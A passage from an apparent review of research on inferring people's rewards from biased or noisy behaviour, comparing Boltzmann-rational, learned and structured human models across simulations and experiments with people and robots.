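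Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often inferred rewards better than those who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Suppose a short-sighted person with γ = 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now instead of a larger reward in three days. If she makes no random errors, the later reward must be worth less than 8 to her. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that it is worth less than 1.03. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted but guesses γ = 0.7 puts the limit at 2.9, which is still too low but closer. Chan and colleagues also simulated observers who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed planning horizon. They also did better than observers who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice.

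These results are less relevant to real people than they look. Each simulated person has one bias, which comes from the same list as the observer's models. In that case, a partial correction usually moves the estimate towards the truth. In the canteen with two opposing biases, correcting only one moved the estimate away from the truth. Apart from the two forms of short-sightedness, the simulations don't show what happens when an observer corrects for a bias the person doesn't have. The Boltzmann-rational observer used a fixed β of 10, and a lower β would have made its mistaken estimates less confident. The simulations are good evidence that ignoring a bias can cause large errors, but much weaker evidence that adding a guess about someone's bias will help.

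### A planner learned from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid guessing the bias by using their neural-network planner. Their simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried rewards. They simulated six basic kinds of person: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, two hyperbolic discounters (one who foresees temptation and one who doesn't), one who overestimates how likely the most probable outcome is, and one who underestimates it. Adding Boltzmann noise to each gave six more. Each of the 12 kinds supplied 8,000 complete policies as data, far more than anyone could collect from a real person.

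In the known-reward method, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000.

The joint method used no known rewards. It had four steps:

1. Simulate 7,000 perfect planners with random rewards.
2. Train the network to imitate them.
3. Use this near-rational planner to make a first guess at the rewards behind the 8,000 policies.
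4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit the policies.

Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in every grid. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational planner, then inferred rewards without adjusting it further. They also tested an exact planner that calculated values directly and assumed near-perfect choice. They scored each method by finding the best plan for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the attainable true reward that plan collected.

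| Method | People without random error | People with random error | All 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network, known-reward method | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network, joint method | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network, joint method without the near-rational start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
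| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions, but much of their advantage did not come from modelling systematic bias. An observer who knew only whether a person made random errors, and used the better fixed assumption for each case, would have averaged 85.7 per cent, almost as good as the joint method. This is 6 points above the Boltzmann assumption, compared with 10 for the known-reward method.

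Nearly all of the other four points came from the two hyperbolic discounters with random error. The known-reward method recovered about 99 per cent of the reward for them, compared with 76 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption. The joint method also recovered 76 per cent, so the improvement depended on the known rewards. For people who overestimated the most likely outcome, the known-reward method did about five points worse than the better fixed assumption, whether or not they made random errors. Schwarzer and colleagues later used known rewards to train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

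### The best predictions and the worst rewards

Without the near-rational start, the joint method recovered almost none of the reward. Yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. Shah and colleagues tested predictions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the perfect planner, the results were:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Attainable reward recovered |
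|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Network, known-reward method | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network, joint method | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network, joint method without the near-rational start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Anyone choosing a method by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst one and rejected the best. The exact planner's low score is partly an artefact, because several moves are often equally good and it gets no credit when it picks a different one from the person. The score of 72.4 per cent is harder to dismiss as an artefact.

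The collapse seems to be a case of lost identifiability rather than an ordinary training failure, which would have produced a poor fit. The fit was the best of all. Because the planner and the inferred rewards together predicted moves around new walls, they must have contained information about where the person was heading. But that information was in a form only that planner could use, since a perfect planner given the same rewards went to the wrong places.

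The method scored the same for all 12 kinds of person, recovering 2.6 per cent of the reward with a margin of 3.7. This suggests that the highest inferred rewards depended on the random numbers from which training started, not on the person. That would happen if the data left the rewards undetermined, because training could then fit the data by adjusting only the planner. The identical figures could also be an error in the table. But when Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards in turn instead of together, again without the near-rational start, the scores differed between kinds of person and were just as bad, with an average of −3.9 per cent.

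It is therefore more likely that the reward was no longer identifiable, because many answers fit the data well and the random start determined which one the training reached. Repeating the training from different starts on the same data would test this. If the fits were equally good but the inferred rewards differed, the data could not have determined the reward.

The near-rational start adds an assumption that people are roughly competent, without making the data more informative. This assumption steers the training towards one of the many answers, which worked because the simulated people were roughly competent.

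### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner was much smaller than the cost of using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their evidence comes from the perfect planner, for whom the exact method recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward and the learning methods about 87. (Their text gives the joint method 86.2 per cent, but in their full results that figure belongs to the version that trains the planner and rewards in turn. The joint version scored 88.5.)

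This comparison favours the exact planner, which assumes near-perfect choice, because the person did choose perfectly. Across all 12 kinds of person, the exact planner averaged 71.9 per cent, well below both learning methods. For a Boltzmann-rational person, it recovered 8.7 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for either learning method. Approximation lowered recovery by about 9 points for people without random error, while learning raised it by about 40 points for people with random error.

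These figures show that a learned planner is better than one that makes no proper allowance for noise, but not that it is better than a simple model. Shah and colleagues do not report results for the obvious competitor, an exact Boltzmann-rational planner with a suitable β. Such a planner might well have matched the learning methods for most of the 12, with the noisy hyperbolic discounters the most likely exception.

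The exact planner's results also complicate Chan and colleagues' warning about unmodelled bias. For the five kinds of biased person without random error, it did not model the bias but still recovered between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent of the reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person usually still reaches the best square, and that an assistant that knows where this square is can collect most of the reward. Log loss is a stricter measure, because it penalises an observer who identifies the best square but gets the sizes of the other rewards wrong. Skalse and Abate drew a similar distinction in their proofs between finding the best behaviour and getting the whole ranking right. The harm from an unmodelled bias therefore depends on how the observer will use the reward.

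### Adjusting β instead of adding a bias term

If much of the benefit of a learned planner comes from modeling the noise accurately, estimating β might be an easier way to get that benefit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using grid worlds with three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a route, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops. They estimated β separately for each kind from 20 responses on tasks with known rewards. The observer then had to infer a new reward from five more responses.

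When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, an observer who estimated β did about as well as one who knew the true β. An observer who assumed β = 1 did much worse when people's choices were very noisy. Overestimating β was generally more harmful than underestimating it. If someone prefers soup to a sandwich by one point but takes the sandwich by mistake, her true preference gives that choice a probability of 27 per cent with β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 with β = 10. An observer whose β is too high can therefore almost rule out the true preference after a single mistake, while one whose β is too low only learns more slowly.

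Ghosal and colleagues argue for erring on the low side when choosing β, partly because of a proposition that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a best fit whatever β is assumed. As printed, the proposition is too strong. If she always chooses soup over another dish, a preference of two points fits her choices better than a preference of one point, even if one point is the truth. Her choices will still never be evidence against the correct ranking of the two dishes. Erring low does have a drawback. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the Boltzmann assumption lost 12 points for people who made no random errors, but assuming perfect planning for people who did make them lost 37.

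Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases and compared three observers. One assumed β = 1, one estimated β, and one used the exact model of the bias. Estimating β helped with short-sightedness and with attention to peaks, but not with optimism. Under short-sightedness, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever the person wanted, so an estimate from one task carried over to the next. Under optimism, the best-fitting β varied much more with what the person wanted.

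Even where estimating β helped, the exact bias model often did much better. The gap remained even for extremely short-sighted people (γ = 0.1), whose behaviour the Boltzmann-rational model could fit almost perfectly. That model fitted about equally well with every candidate reward function, so the good fit did not help identify what they wanted.

The best β also affects which kind of feedback an observer should request. When people were equally noisy in both, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. Someone who demonstrates a route at random will probably reveal little, whereas the observer can choose a useful comparison. Ghosal and colleagues also studied seven real people who knew the reward they were meant to pursue, and made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Estimating β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference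 to inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request.

These results explain part of what Chan and colleagues found. Some of the damage from ignoring a bias comes from trusting the behaviour too much, and an observer can reduce that damage without knowing what the bias is. Reducing the rest requires the right model of the bias.

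### Options the person never noticed

People also choose badly because they overlook good options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts because of their flashy packet. Since she never considered the cheaper, larger pack, her purchase is not evidence of which she would prefer. An observer who thinks she considered both will wrongly conclude that she likes flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

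An observer can assume that a person considered every option or add a model of limited attention, and either approach can be wrong. Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid containing lava, who always took the best route they had considered. The researchers varied which routes each person considered and which ones the observer assumed she had considered. Regret is how much worse the observer's plan was than the plan based on the correct set of routes, so negative regret means that the mistake improved the plan.

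| Routes the observer assumes | Did the person consider the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

If the person considered the best route, wrong assumptions about which other routes she considered made almost no difference on average. An observer who thinks she rejected routes she never saw still learns something true, because she would have rejected them anyway. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects of assuming too many routes and assuming too few cancel exactly. Swapping the person's set of routes with the observer's turns every loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the swapped pair.

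Overlooking the best route is more serious. It is worst when the observer also leaves out the poor routes that the person did consider, because her choice may then be the worst in the observer's set. One simulated person had only bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the observer's set was shorter and crossed less lava than hers, so the observer concluded that she liked lava and long walks.

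Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. That favours the simpler model, in which the person considered everything. The evidence for their suggestion is thin, because each row of the table summarises only 24 cases and a few cases with very high regret account for most of the average of 2.059. The median regret was zero in every row. A large set also doesn't help in the peanut example. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the observer's set contained just one extra route, which avoided the lava, and this caused a regret of 0.67.

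### When feedback is noisier than expected

More recent simulations combine several kinds of feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, trained a neural network to infer one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Each kind of feedback had its own simple model of error. They then made one kind less reliable than the network assumed, for example by generating comparisons with a lower β. The table gives the share of its original performance that each method kept in two grid worlds:

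| Unreliable feedback | Using only that kind | Using all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stops | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |
| All four | – | 43% and 50% |

Combining different types of feedback protected the network against every error except unreliable demonstrations. Each grid-world dataset contained only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so giving too much weight to a single demonstration was enough to halve performance.

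Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β does no harm if it is the same in every situation. This is no longer true when one reward is inferred from several kinds of feedback, because a wrong β for one kind gives it too much weight. The simulations don't isolate this effect, because the unreliable feedback also contained less information, and Baur and colleagues don't report how well the network would have done if it had known the true noise level. The results support using varied feedback more clearly than they support any particular human model.

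More feedback doesn't remove the error caused by an observer misunderstanding what people are responding to. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) simulates raters who follow the two-option Boltzmann model exactly and an observer who has a slightly inaccurate description of what they are comparing. The accompanying theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward by a sampling term, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, a term for the inaccurate description, which doesn't shrink, and a small term from the fitting method. Villin and colleagues similarly conclude that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the goal, the bias remains however many demonstrations they give.

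### People who are still learning

Someone who is still learning what she likes makes mistakes that stop once she has learned. Suppose a new customer at the canteen expects to prefer sandwiches by one point, but discovers after 25 lunches that she prefers soup by one point. Her β is 1 throughout. An observer who ignores the learning and uses the log-odds of all her choices will on average estimate her preference for soup at about 0.47 after 100 lunches and 0.94 after 1,000. More data corrects the simple model's early error, which did not happen in the example of the sandwiches by the till.

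*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this without simulations. If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and her beliefs about the rewards converge on the truth fast enough, this averaging recovers the rewards up to a constant. An observer who assumes only that her average loss per choice shrinks to zero can find her best action, but not how much she values the others. She might take soup every day because she likes nothing else, or because she likes everything equally. Random errors help because they show how she ranks the dishes she seldom takes.

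An observer can also model how a person learns. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from how a learner's behaviour changes from one stage to the next. This uses the early mistakes as evidence instead of relying on later choices to outweigh them, but it requires a correct model of that learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), for example, assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. In Hong and colleagues' simulations of half-trained Lunar Lander pilots, the inferred reward got worse as the model of the pilot became less accurate.

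*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) has the observer specify how far each of several demonstrators falls short of the best behaviour, but not what form their errors take. The observer finds every reward function compatible with each demonstrator, then keeps those compatible with all of them. This can recover the right set of reward functions if one demonstrator is nearly optimal, or if the demonstrators together cover enough of the possible behaviour. The observer still needs to know how far each one falls short, which usually requires knowing something about the reward.

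### Which model did best

| Error in the simulated person | Best model | How the alternatives did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bias of a known type | Exact model of the bias | The right type with the wrong strength often beat Boltzmann with β = 10, which could be worse than the prior | *Human irrationality* |
| A bias without random error | Exact planner that ignored the bias (87.5–98.9% of the reward) | Learned planners recovered 81–92% | Shah and colleagues |
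| Random error only | Boltzmann and learned planners, about equal (91%) | Assuming perfect planning recovered under 10% | Shah and colleagues |
| Hyperbolic discounting with random error | Planner learned from known rewards (99%) | Boltzmann, and a planner learned without known rewards, recovered 76% | Shah and colleagues |
| Short-sightedness or attention to peaks | Exact model of the bias | Boltzmann with an estimated β beat β = 1 | Ghosal and colleagues |
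| Optimism | Exact model of the bias | Estimating β did not help | Ghosal and colleagues |
| Overlooking inferior options | No clear winner | Assuming too many or too few options was neutral on average | Freedman and colleagues |
| Overlooking the best option | Correct set of options | Assuming extra options did harm, most of all when the observer also left out options the person had considered | Freedman and colleagues |
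| Comparisons, ratings or stops noisier than assumed | Simple error models with all four kinds of feedback | A single kind of feedback kept 22–79% of its performance | Baur and colleagues |

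## Experiments with people and robots

Simulations contain only the errors their designers thought of. Experiments with real people also include errors the designers missed, but the experimenter can't look up a person's true reward. Experimenters usually address this with a known-reward task, in which they pay people for points or tell them what to aim for, and assume that people pursue that goal.

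Researchers have scored human models by how well they predict people's choices, how well a robot performs when it uses them, and how accurately they recover the reward. Only the third measure tests value inference directly, and it is the least common. Most experiments that favour structured models used one of the other two.

### Acting and teaching

Milli and Dragan measured how well reward could be recovered from the behavior of people who sometimes knew that someone would learn from them. Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn, by watching one person go by, whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person, who simply pursues her own reward, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person, who also wants the robot to learn, always takes the grass because that shows it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden,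 both keep to the pavement.

A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. If both robots start with a 50 per cent probability that grass is allowed and then see her take the pavement, the literal robot lowers that probability to 33 per cent. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

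The pedagogic model, which is the structured one, adds a second motive to the Boltzmann-rational model. At each step, the person also gains something by raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward. Teaching changes behaviour in a consistent direction, as a bias does, although it isn't an error, and a robot that ignores it can misinterpret the person's behaviour.

### The payoff ranking

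Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. The payoff can be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward it goes on to earn. Writing U(person, robot) for the payoff:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with her.
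2. The pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to the literal robot. She need not do so perfectly, but the proof assumes that she does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help.

With the log loss from the simulations as the measure, where lower is better, the grass example gives:

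| Person | Robot | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Infinite |

The last loss is infinite because a literal person sometimes takes the pavement even when the grass is allowed, and the pedagogic robot then becomes certain that the grass isn't allowed. The literal robot learns too little from a teacher, but it doesn't become certain of something false.

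Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer. The ranking supports this for the worst case, since the literal robot's worst payoff is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. It doesn't show that the literal robot is better on average. Suppose the four payoffs, in ranked order, are 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Using a literal robot with a teacher then loses 9 points, while using a pedagogic robot with a literal person loses only 0.1. An engineer who thought both kinds of person equally likely should choose the pedagogic robot.

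### Sixty people on coloured tiles

To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan reused an experiment that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point.

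One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group learned that someone else would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe.

Each robot started with all eight reward functions equally likely, watched a route and guessed the most probable reward function. The robots differed only in their model of the human. The researchers also tested them on simulated people who followed the two models exactly. In those tests, the pedagogic robot learned more from teachers than the literal robot did, as the theory requires.

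With real people, the most accurate combination was the literal robot learning from people who were trying to teach. The pedagogic robot with the same people came second, the literal robot with people who were not teaching came third, and the pedagogic robot with people who were not teaching came last. The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, but its lead with the teachers was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the added structure failed to help where it should have helped most, but not that it did harm there.

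The pedagogic model had also predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model, but the robot's inferences gained nothing from this.

### Why better prediction did not help

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were not teaching, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of people better in the group with no one to teach, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0 per cent of people better in the teaching group. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people taught and the rest did not, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

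The researchers also tried a mixture model, in which each move follows the pedagogic model with some probability and the literal model otherwise. A probability of one half best fitted the teaching group as a whole. When every simulated person mixed the two models in this proportion, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 97 per cent. When each simulated person instead had the proportion that fitted one real participant, accuracy fell to 90 per cent again, so the differences between people lowered accuracy more than the average departure from the pedagogic model did.

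This accounts for only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify, and the literal robot performed better under those departures as well.

The mixture model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan point to their theorem that a better predictor can be a worse basis for inference. The details of the fit suggest a more specific reason. Adding just 1 per cent of one model to the other greatly improved the predictions. Suppose a move has a probability of one in a million under the pedagogic model and one half under the literal model. Mixing in 1 per cent of the literal model raises the move's probability to about 0.005,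 roughly 5,000 times higher. But if the move was equally surprising whichever colours were safe, its probability rises by the same factor under all eight reward functions, which does not help the robot infer the reward.

The experiment covers one task, one structured model and eight reward functions, and it measures only whether the robot's first guess was right. The structured model also describes a motive that people have when they know someone is learning from them. Modeling short-sightedness or false beliefs instead might work better, because people don't adopt or drop those when they receive new instructions.

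Milli and Dragan suggest instead making robots that people find easier to teach. The ranking gives this some support, since a person who adapts to a literal robot does at least as well as one who does not adapt.

### False beliefs about how a game works

Added structure has worked better when researchers can learn a person's error separately, on tasks with known rewards. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, 2018) assume that people plan almost optimally but have false beliefs about what their actions do, like a driver who skids on an icy road. Their method first finds the beliefs that would make a person's behaviour nearly optimal on the tasks with known rewards. It then holds those beliefs fixed while inferring what the person wants on a new task.

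Even when the reward is known, a single task may not identify the beliefs. Suppose someone has to reach a particular square and wanders about. A belief that every move leads straight to the square would explain her wandering, but it would explain any other behaviour equally well. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, so that the same beliefs have to explain journeys to different places. They also use a prior that people expect only outcomes that are possible in the real world, although they may be wrong about which action produces which.

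They tested reward recovery only on simulated people in a grid world. An observer that assumed these people knew the true rules failed to learn their rewards, while one that had first learned their beliefs succeeded. A third, which estimated beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour, did better than chance but much worse than the second. Similarly, for Shah and colleagues' noisy hyperbolic discounters, only the method with known rewards recovered what the discounters wanted.

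The study with real people measured task performance. Twelve people played a version of Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Hong and colleagues also used this spacecraft game. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The beliefs fitted to their play described a game that runs more slowly than the real one. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where a player expected each action to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there.

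With the assistant, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, because they could switch between thrusters quickly enough to keep the craft stable.

These are large effects, but Reddy and colleagues compared the assistant only with having no assistant. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft might help a beginner even if the designers knew nothing about her beliefs. A comparison with an assistant that only slowed the game down would have shown how much of the improvement came from the human model.

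### Choices that involve risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared the Boltzmann-rational model with a structured one based on cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people judge risks. In the structured model, large gains and losses count for less than in proportion to their size, losses can weigh more than gains, and people misjudge probabilities according to a formula:

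perceived probability = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

Here p is the true probability and c is a number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.6, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 13 per cent. The model then applies the Boltzmann formula to these distorted values. It has six parameters, compared with one for the Boltzmann-rational model.

| Participants | Task | Measure | Result for the risk-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
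| 30, online | Stop or accelerate at a yellow light | Fit to choices | Better when the light turned red 5% of the time, no different at 95% |
| 50, online | Choose a stable or an unstable tower of cups | Fit to choices | Much better |
| 10, in the laboratory | Build a tower with a robot arm | Time taken and distance the arm moved | Both lower |
| 17 | Find a route through two mazes | Prediction of the second maze after fitting to the first | Better on average |

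In the tower task, the stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it earned 21 on average. A Boltzmann-rational model therefore predicts that at least half of people will choose the unstable tower, whatever β is. In fact, most people chose the stable one. If people value n points at n^0.7, the stable tower is worth 8.1 and the unstable one 5.2.

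The laboratory study shows that the structured model can improve a robot's task performance when the reward is known. People built the stable tower in 75 per cent of the trials. A robot that predicted they would build the unstable one kept reaching for the cup they wanted, then had to stop and plan again. However, each of the ten people built only one scored tower with each robot.

The results of the two online studies are weaker evidence, because Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. With six parameters and a choice between two options, the structured model was almost certain to fit closely. The researchers warn that a robot with little data could overfit, and note that both models learned from the same amount of data.

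The mazes provide better evidence of prediction and an unusual clue about the cause. Twelve of the 17 people chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points. Fifteen chose a safe 0.9 points with a small chance of 0.1 more over a route that gave 1.6 points but carried a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. Neither choice maximises the expected score. Overweighting small probabilities explains both choices, whereas a general liking for safety explains only the second and a liking for gambles only the first. If people treat a 5 per cent chance as 13 per cent, the 25-point gamble is worth 3.25 points to them and the risky route only 0.3.

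None of these studies measured recovered reward. The robot knew the points and fines in advance, so any other motive had to appear as misjudged risk. Drivers who stopped when the chance of a red light was only 5 per cent may have disliked the idea of running one. Some of the people who avoided the unstable tower may have disliked watching it fall. If so, the bias terms were fitted to a real preference. The robot arm would have reached for the right cup either way, but an assistant that tried to correct these people's supposed mistakes would have worked against them.

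### Counting similar options once

The Boltzmann-rational model also makes a systematic mistake when some options are nearly the same. Suppose two equally good routes pass an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a 50 per cent probability. If there are instead three almost identical routes on the right, the model divides the probability equally among all four, and the left route drops to 25 per cent.

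Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct this by dividing the weight of each route by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

P(route) ∝ exp(value of the route) / density of similar routes

Eighty people took part online, and three were excluded for failing an attention check. One group saw a single good route on each side, and 47.5 per cent chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, saw one good route on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted that 23 per cent of them would go left, and the corrected model predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected model's. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes.

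This is a test of prediction, but the correction matters for inference too, because without it, how much the observer learns depends on how many similar routes the map contains. Suppose a woman prefers one side by one point, β is 1, and the observer has no idea which side it is. With one route on each side, seeing her go left raises the probability that she prefers the left from 50 to 73 per cent, and seeing her go right does the same for the right. With three routes on the right, the Boltzmann-rational observer is 81 per cent sure that she prefers the left after she goes left, but only 63 per cent sure that she prefers the right after she goes right.

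Bobu and colleagues used simulations to compare how well the corrected model and the Boltzmann-rational model infer the reward, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations generated by each model. Each did better when the simulated people followed it, so the corrected model's added structure made inference worse when they were Boltzmann-rational. The case for adding that structure depends on the online study, in which real people behaved more as the corrected model predicts.

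The researchers used a real robot arm to measure how consistent each model's inferences were. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. A robot can't compare a demonstration with every path the arm might have taken, so it uses a random sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues drew ten such samples and checked how much the inferred rewards differed between them. In the laptop task, the corrected model was more consistent with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and no different with 300 or 1,000. When the robot learned from all 12 people together, the Boltzmann-rational model was more consistent.

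Consistent inferences are useful to an engineer, but they can be inaccurate. In the pooled data, a few demonstrations in regions with few alternatives dominated the Boltzmann-rational inference. This kept the answer stable, but it would have been wrong if the people who gave those demonstrations had been unusual. Bobu and colleagues say they don't know which model was closer to the truth.

### Habits

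The corrected model removes a flaw in how the Boltzmann formula counts options. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* tackles the assumption that each mistake is independent of the last one. Suppose a man can walk to work by three routes, and he has taken the slightly longer route A four days running. The Boltzmann-rational model, knowing that he wants to arrive quickly, still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that he chooses a whole policy, with better policies more likely:

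P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Under this model, his first four days reveal which policy he has, and the prediction for day five moves to route A.

The researchers tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a computer game in which two players prepare soup in a cramped kitchen, where the reward was known. Over games of about three minutes, the new model predicted players' actions almost as well as an imitation model trained on a separate set of human games, although it started with no human data. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted no better than chance in any of the three kitchens, partly because players stood still most of the time. When the researchers removed those moments, it improved but remained behind the other two.

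To test task performance, Laidlaw and Dragan trained an artificial partner with each human model and paired it with a simulated person that imitated real players. Partners trained with the new model did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model. Giving the partner a memory of the player's earlier moves made little difference, even though adapting to habits is the model's main appeal.

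Results with a simulated partner may overstate the benefit for real people. The recordings came from *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019), which compared agents trained with a human model to those trained with copies of themselves. The agents trained with the human model cooperated much better with that model, but the improvement was smaller with real people.

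There is good reason to expect some benefit for reward inference too, though Laidlaw and Dragan did not test this. Suppose an observer thinks the man is equally likely to prefer route A or route B by one point. If he chooses afresh each day with β = 1, four days on route A give odds of 55 to 1 that he prefers it. If he chose once and then kept to his habit, the four days count as one choice, and the odds are only 2.7 to 1. Allowing for habits would make the observer less confident, which would have helped in the example of the sandwiches by the till. The observer still could not tell whether he takes route A out of habit or because he likes the view.

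### How much to assume as data accumulate

An engineer with plenty of data could drop the assumption that people pursue rewards and train a neural network to predict what they do. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches for human–robot interaction (HRI). The experiments used simulated drivers rather than human participants, and measured the reward that the robot earned.

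The robot car had to move left in front of another driver because two trucks ahead blocked the middle and right-hand lanes. In the structured model, the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and knows what the robot is about to do. The robot inferred the weights from examples of driving. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted the driver's next moves without using rewards.

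When the structured assumptions were exactly right, the robot merged successfully even before it had any data on how drivers react to other cars. Its model already implied that people avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room. The black-box robot waited for the driver to pass. Collecting its own data didn't help, because it never tried to merge and so never observed anyone making room. It matched the structured robot only when the researchers supplied examples of ideal merges, and it needed roughly ten times as much data to do so.

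Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated drivers in eight ways that broke the structured model's assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and one kind tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model still did better at first in every case. With enough data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but never did better than the structured model.

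This result is weaker support for keeping a wrong structure than it appears, because it was partly luck. The structured model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front of him, which earned more reward over the whole drive than waiting. With accurate predictions, the robot would have stayed behind, because it planned only a few steps ahead, too few to account for the later benefit. The wrong prediction made up for the short planning, much as the two biases cancelled out in the canteen. Swamy and colleagues expect that in most other settings a black-box model with the right data would eventually outperform the structured one.

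A robot's performance is therefore an unreliable sign that its human model is correct. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found that a human model's resemblance to human behaviour is also an unreliable sign of how well a robot trained with it will perform. The researchers fitted several human models to recorded human data, measured how closely each model's behaviour resembled people's, and used each model to train robots for highway driving and for handing over objects. The models that resembled people most closely did not consistently produce the best robots, and the relationship between resemblance and robot performance varied by task. The ranking by resemblance also changed substantially when the researchers described the movements differently.

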